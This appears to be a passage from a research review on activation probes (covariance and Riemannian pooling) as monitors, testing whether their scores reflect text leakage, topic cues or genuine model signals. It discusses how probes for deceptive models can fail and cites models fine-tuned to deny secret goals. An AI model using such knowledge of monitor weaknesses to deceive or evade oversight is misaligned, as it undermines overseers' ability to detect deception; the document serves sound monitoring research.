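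Riemannian pooling beat mean pooling by 0.04 to 0.05 on the first three datasets. Konior and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the geometric averaging, because an encoder with random weights produced over half of it. But a nonlinear token probe, which takes the ordinary average of the trained encoder's outputs, also produced nearly half of the gain on CoLA and CREAK, and almost all of it on RTE. Covariance probes also need this token probe as a baseline.

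The gain also seems to depend on the classifier. When Konior and colleagues trained the same standardised classifier on both kinds of features, the Riemannian features' advantage mostly disappeared, and on CREAK it reversed. The Riemannian features scored 0.740, 0.615 and 0.592 on the first three datasets, and the averages scored 0.731, 0.646 and 0.591.

The control, FEVER-Symmetric, pairs most claims with a nearly identical claim that has the opposite label, such as one with a different founding date, so individual words should not predict the label. Konior and colleagues interpret the AUROC of 0.507 as the correct result for a method that doesn't exploit wording.

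A small sample could also produce such a result. With only 316 claims, shuffling the labels gave AUROCs between 0.419 and 0.579 in 95% of cases, so the test could easily miss a true AUROC of 0.55. But a closer look at the data suggests a third explanation, that two effects cancelled out.

Konior and colleagues split the claims at random into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. Most pairs therefore had one claim in the training data and the other in the test data. A probe that recognises wording gives the test claim its near-twin's label, and that label is always wrong. This explains why mean pooling did worse than guessing. The table separates the 228 claims that have a near-twin from the 88 that do not.

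| Method | All claims | Claims with a twin | Claims without a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.425 | 0.357 | 0.601 |
| Riemannian pooling | 0.509 | 0.445 | 0.662 |

Riemannian pooling also scored below 0.5 on the paired claims, though not as far below as mean pooling, and well above 0.5 on the unpaired claims. (The 0.509 and 0.507 come from separate runs of the same experiment.) Its overall score near 0.5 combines these results, so it doesn't show that the method is free of leakage. The score on unpaired claims could reflect giveaways in the wording or BERT's knowledge of the facts.

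A better test would keep both claims of a pair on the same side of the split, then check how often the probe gives the true claim the higher score. A probe that relied on shared wording would do so about 50% of the time. With the 114 pairs that Konior and colleagues identified, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so the test could detect a success rate of 65% but not one of 55%.

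### A worked test for leakage

Suppose a covariance probe detects false answers with an AUROC of 0.80. The answers cover ten equally common topics. In five of them 80% of the answers are false, and in the other five 20% are. A detector that knows only the topic would give every answer in the first group a high score and every answer in the second a low one. A random false answer comes from the first group with probability 0.8, and a random true answer comes from the second with probability 0.8. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

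0.8 · 0.8 + ½ · (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8) = 0.80.

The probe's whole score could therefore come from detecting the topic. The table compares a detector that detects topic alone with one that detects false answers equally well in every topic.

| Test | Detects only the topic | Detects false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC within each topic | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Train on nine topics, test on the tenth | About 0.50 | About 0.80 |
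| Reword an answer | Little change in score | Little change in score |
| Replace a true answer with a false one | Little change in score | Score usually rises |

The first step is to train simple text classifiers on the same splits, one using only length and another using only word counts. For a covariance or correlation probe, the word-count classifier should be nonlinear, because centred matrices involve products of word frequencies. If that classifier also reaches 0.80, the probe's score is not evidence of anything that requires access to activations.

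The next step is to split the data by question and by topic, keeping all answers to a question and all paraphrases of it on the same side of the split. Rewording can show whether a probe depends on particular phrases, but it can't expose a topic detector, because it changes neither the topic nor whether the answer is true. Replacing a true answer with a false one of similar length can, because it changes the truth of the answer while keeping the topic the same.

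Researchers should also try to predict the topic from the same features. If they fail, topic leakage is unlikely. If they succeed, leakage is possible but not certain, because the probe may ignore the topic information in its input. The AUROC within each topic is a more direct test of what the probe uses.

### Identical text, different model

The strongest control uses text that contains no clue to the label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used such text to study whether a model's activations show when it learned a fact. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and assigned the strings at random to different stages of fine-tuning. The test questions differed only in the string. Linear probes distinguished strings from the first and last stages with about 90% accuracy, including strings held out from the probes' training.

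The same kind of probe was right 50% of the time on a model without the fine-tuning. This rules out a clue in the strings themselves, so the signal must come from how the fine-tuning changed the model. The probe was first-order, but the design would also suit a second-order probe if the texts were long enough to estimate a covariance.

For deception, the equivalent is to give the same transcript to an honest model and a deceptive one, so that any classifier that uses only the text must score exactly 0.5. Fine-tuning also changes activations in ways unrelated to honesty, so the comparison needs pairs of models that differ only in training unrelated to honesty. If researchers instead create the deception with a secret instruction, the activations on later tokens may encode the instruction's wording, so researchers should test the probe on instructions worded differently from those in its training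 data.

### Text baselines in practice

For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in a detail that cannot affect the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory. A family counts as sensitive if changing the detail lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which divides its probability by about 1.65 or more. Half of the 140 families in the main set were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B.

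Their main probe is first-order. It averages the last prompt token's activation vector over a family's four versions and predicts whether the family is sensitive. They tested it on 135 families, keeping each family's four versions together.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the input embeddings | 0.567 |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the model's uncertainty about its next token | 0.727 |
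| Probe at layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Probe trained to predict whether the model answers correctly | 0.766 |

Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.503. The layer-18 probe was clearly better than the text classifiers, so the wording doesn't explain all of its success. Its advantage over the model's own uncertainty was much less clear. Across 10,000 random samples of families, Mishra and colleagues found an average AUROC difference of 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. They would need roughly ten times as many families to resolve a difference that small.

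A version of the topic problem also appeared on 15 new families, where an earlier probe reached 0.820 overall but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two types of problem. The probe gave high scores to one type, and most problems of that type were sensitive. 71% of the families shared a template with another family, so keeping each family on one side of the split did not fully separate the training and test data.

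Their test on new areas of physics is harder to interpret because it is unclear which labels were shuffled. The probe reached 0.750 on areas it had not seen, compared with an average of 0.734 with shuffled labels. Shuffling the sensitivity labels should give about 0.5. If they shuffled the labels for areas of physics instead, the result would mean that a new area is no harder than a random group of problems, which would count in the probe's favour.

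Mishra and colleagues also tried a second-order statistic, the spread of the activation vectors across the four versions. On a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a probe on this spread worked best at layer 44 of 64, with an AUROC of 0.703. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best AUROC was almost the same (0.702), but it came from the input embeddings, before the model had processed anything. Only the comparison across layers revealed this difference. Mishra and colleagues attribute the Llama result to wording and make no claim about monitoring that model.

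### What structure can still show

Structure can differ even when average activity is nearly the same. Rasero (2024) describes two tasks that produced nearly identical patterns of brain activity but different patterns of connectivity. A detector based on average activity would have struggled to tell the tasks apart.

Structural summaries are also useful for comparing models whose neurons don't correspond, because Gram matrices and eigenvalues have the same meaning in every model. A probe that relies partly on content can still be a good monitor if that content correlates with the behaviour in deployment. It will fail when the mix of topics changes, so developers would need to test it on the topics they expect.

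To show that structure reveals something about the model, a study would have to give the same texts to models that behave differently and find that a covariance probe tells the models apart better than a probe on the means. Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest with their fine-tuned models that denied having secret goals, but the covariance probe had no overall advantage on them.
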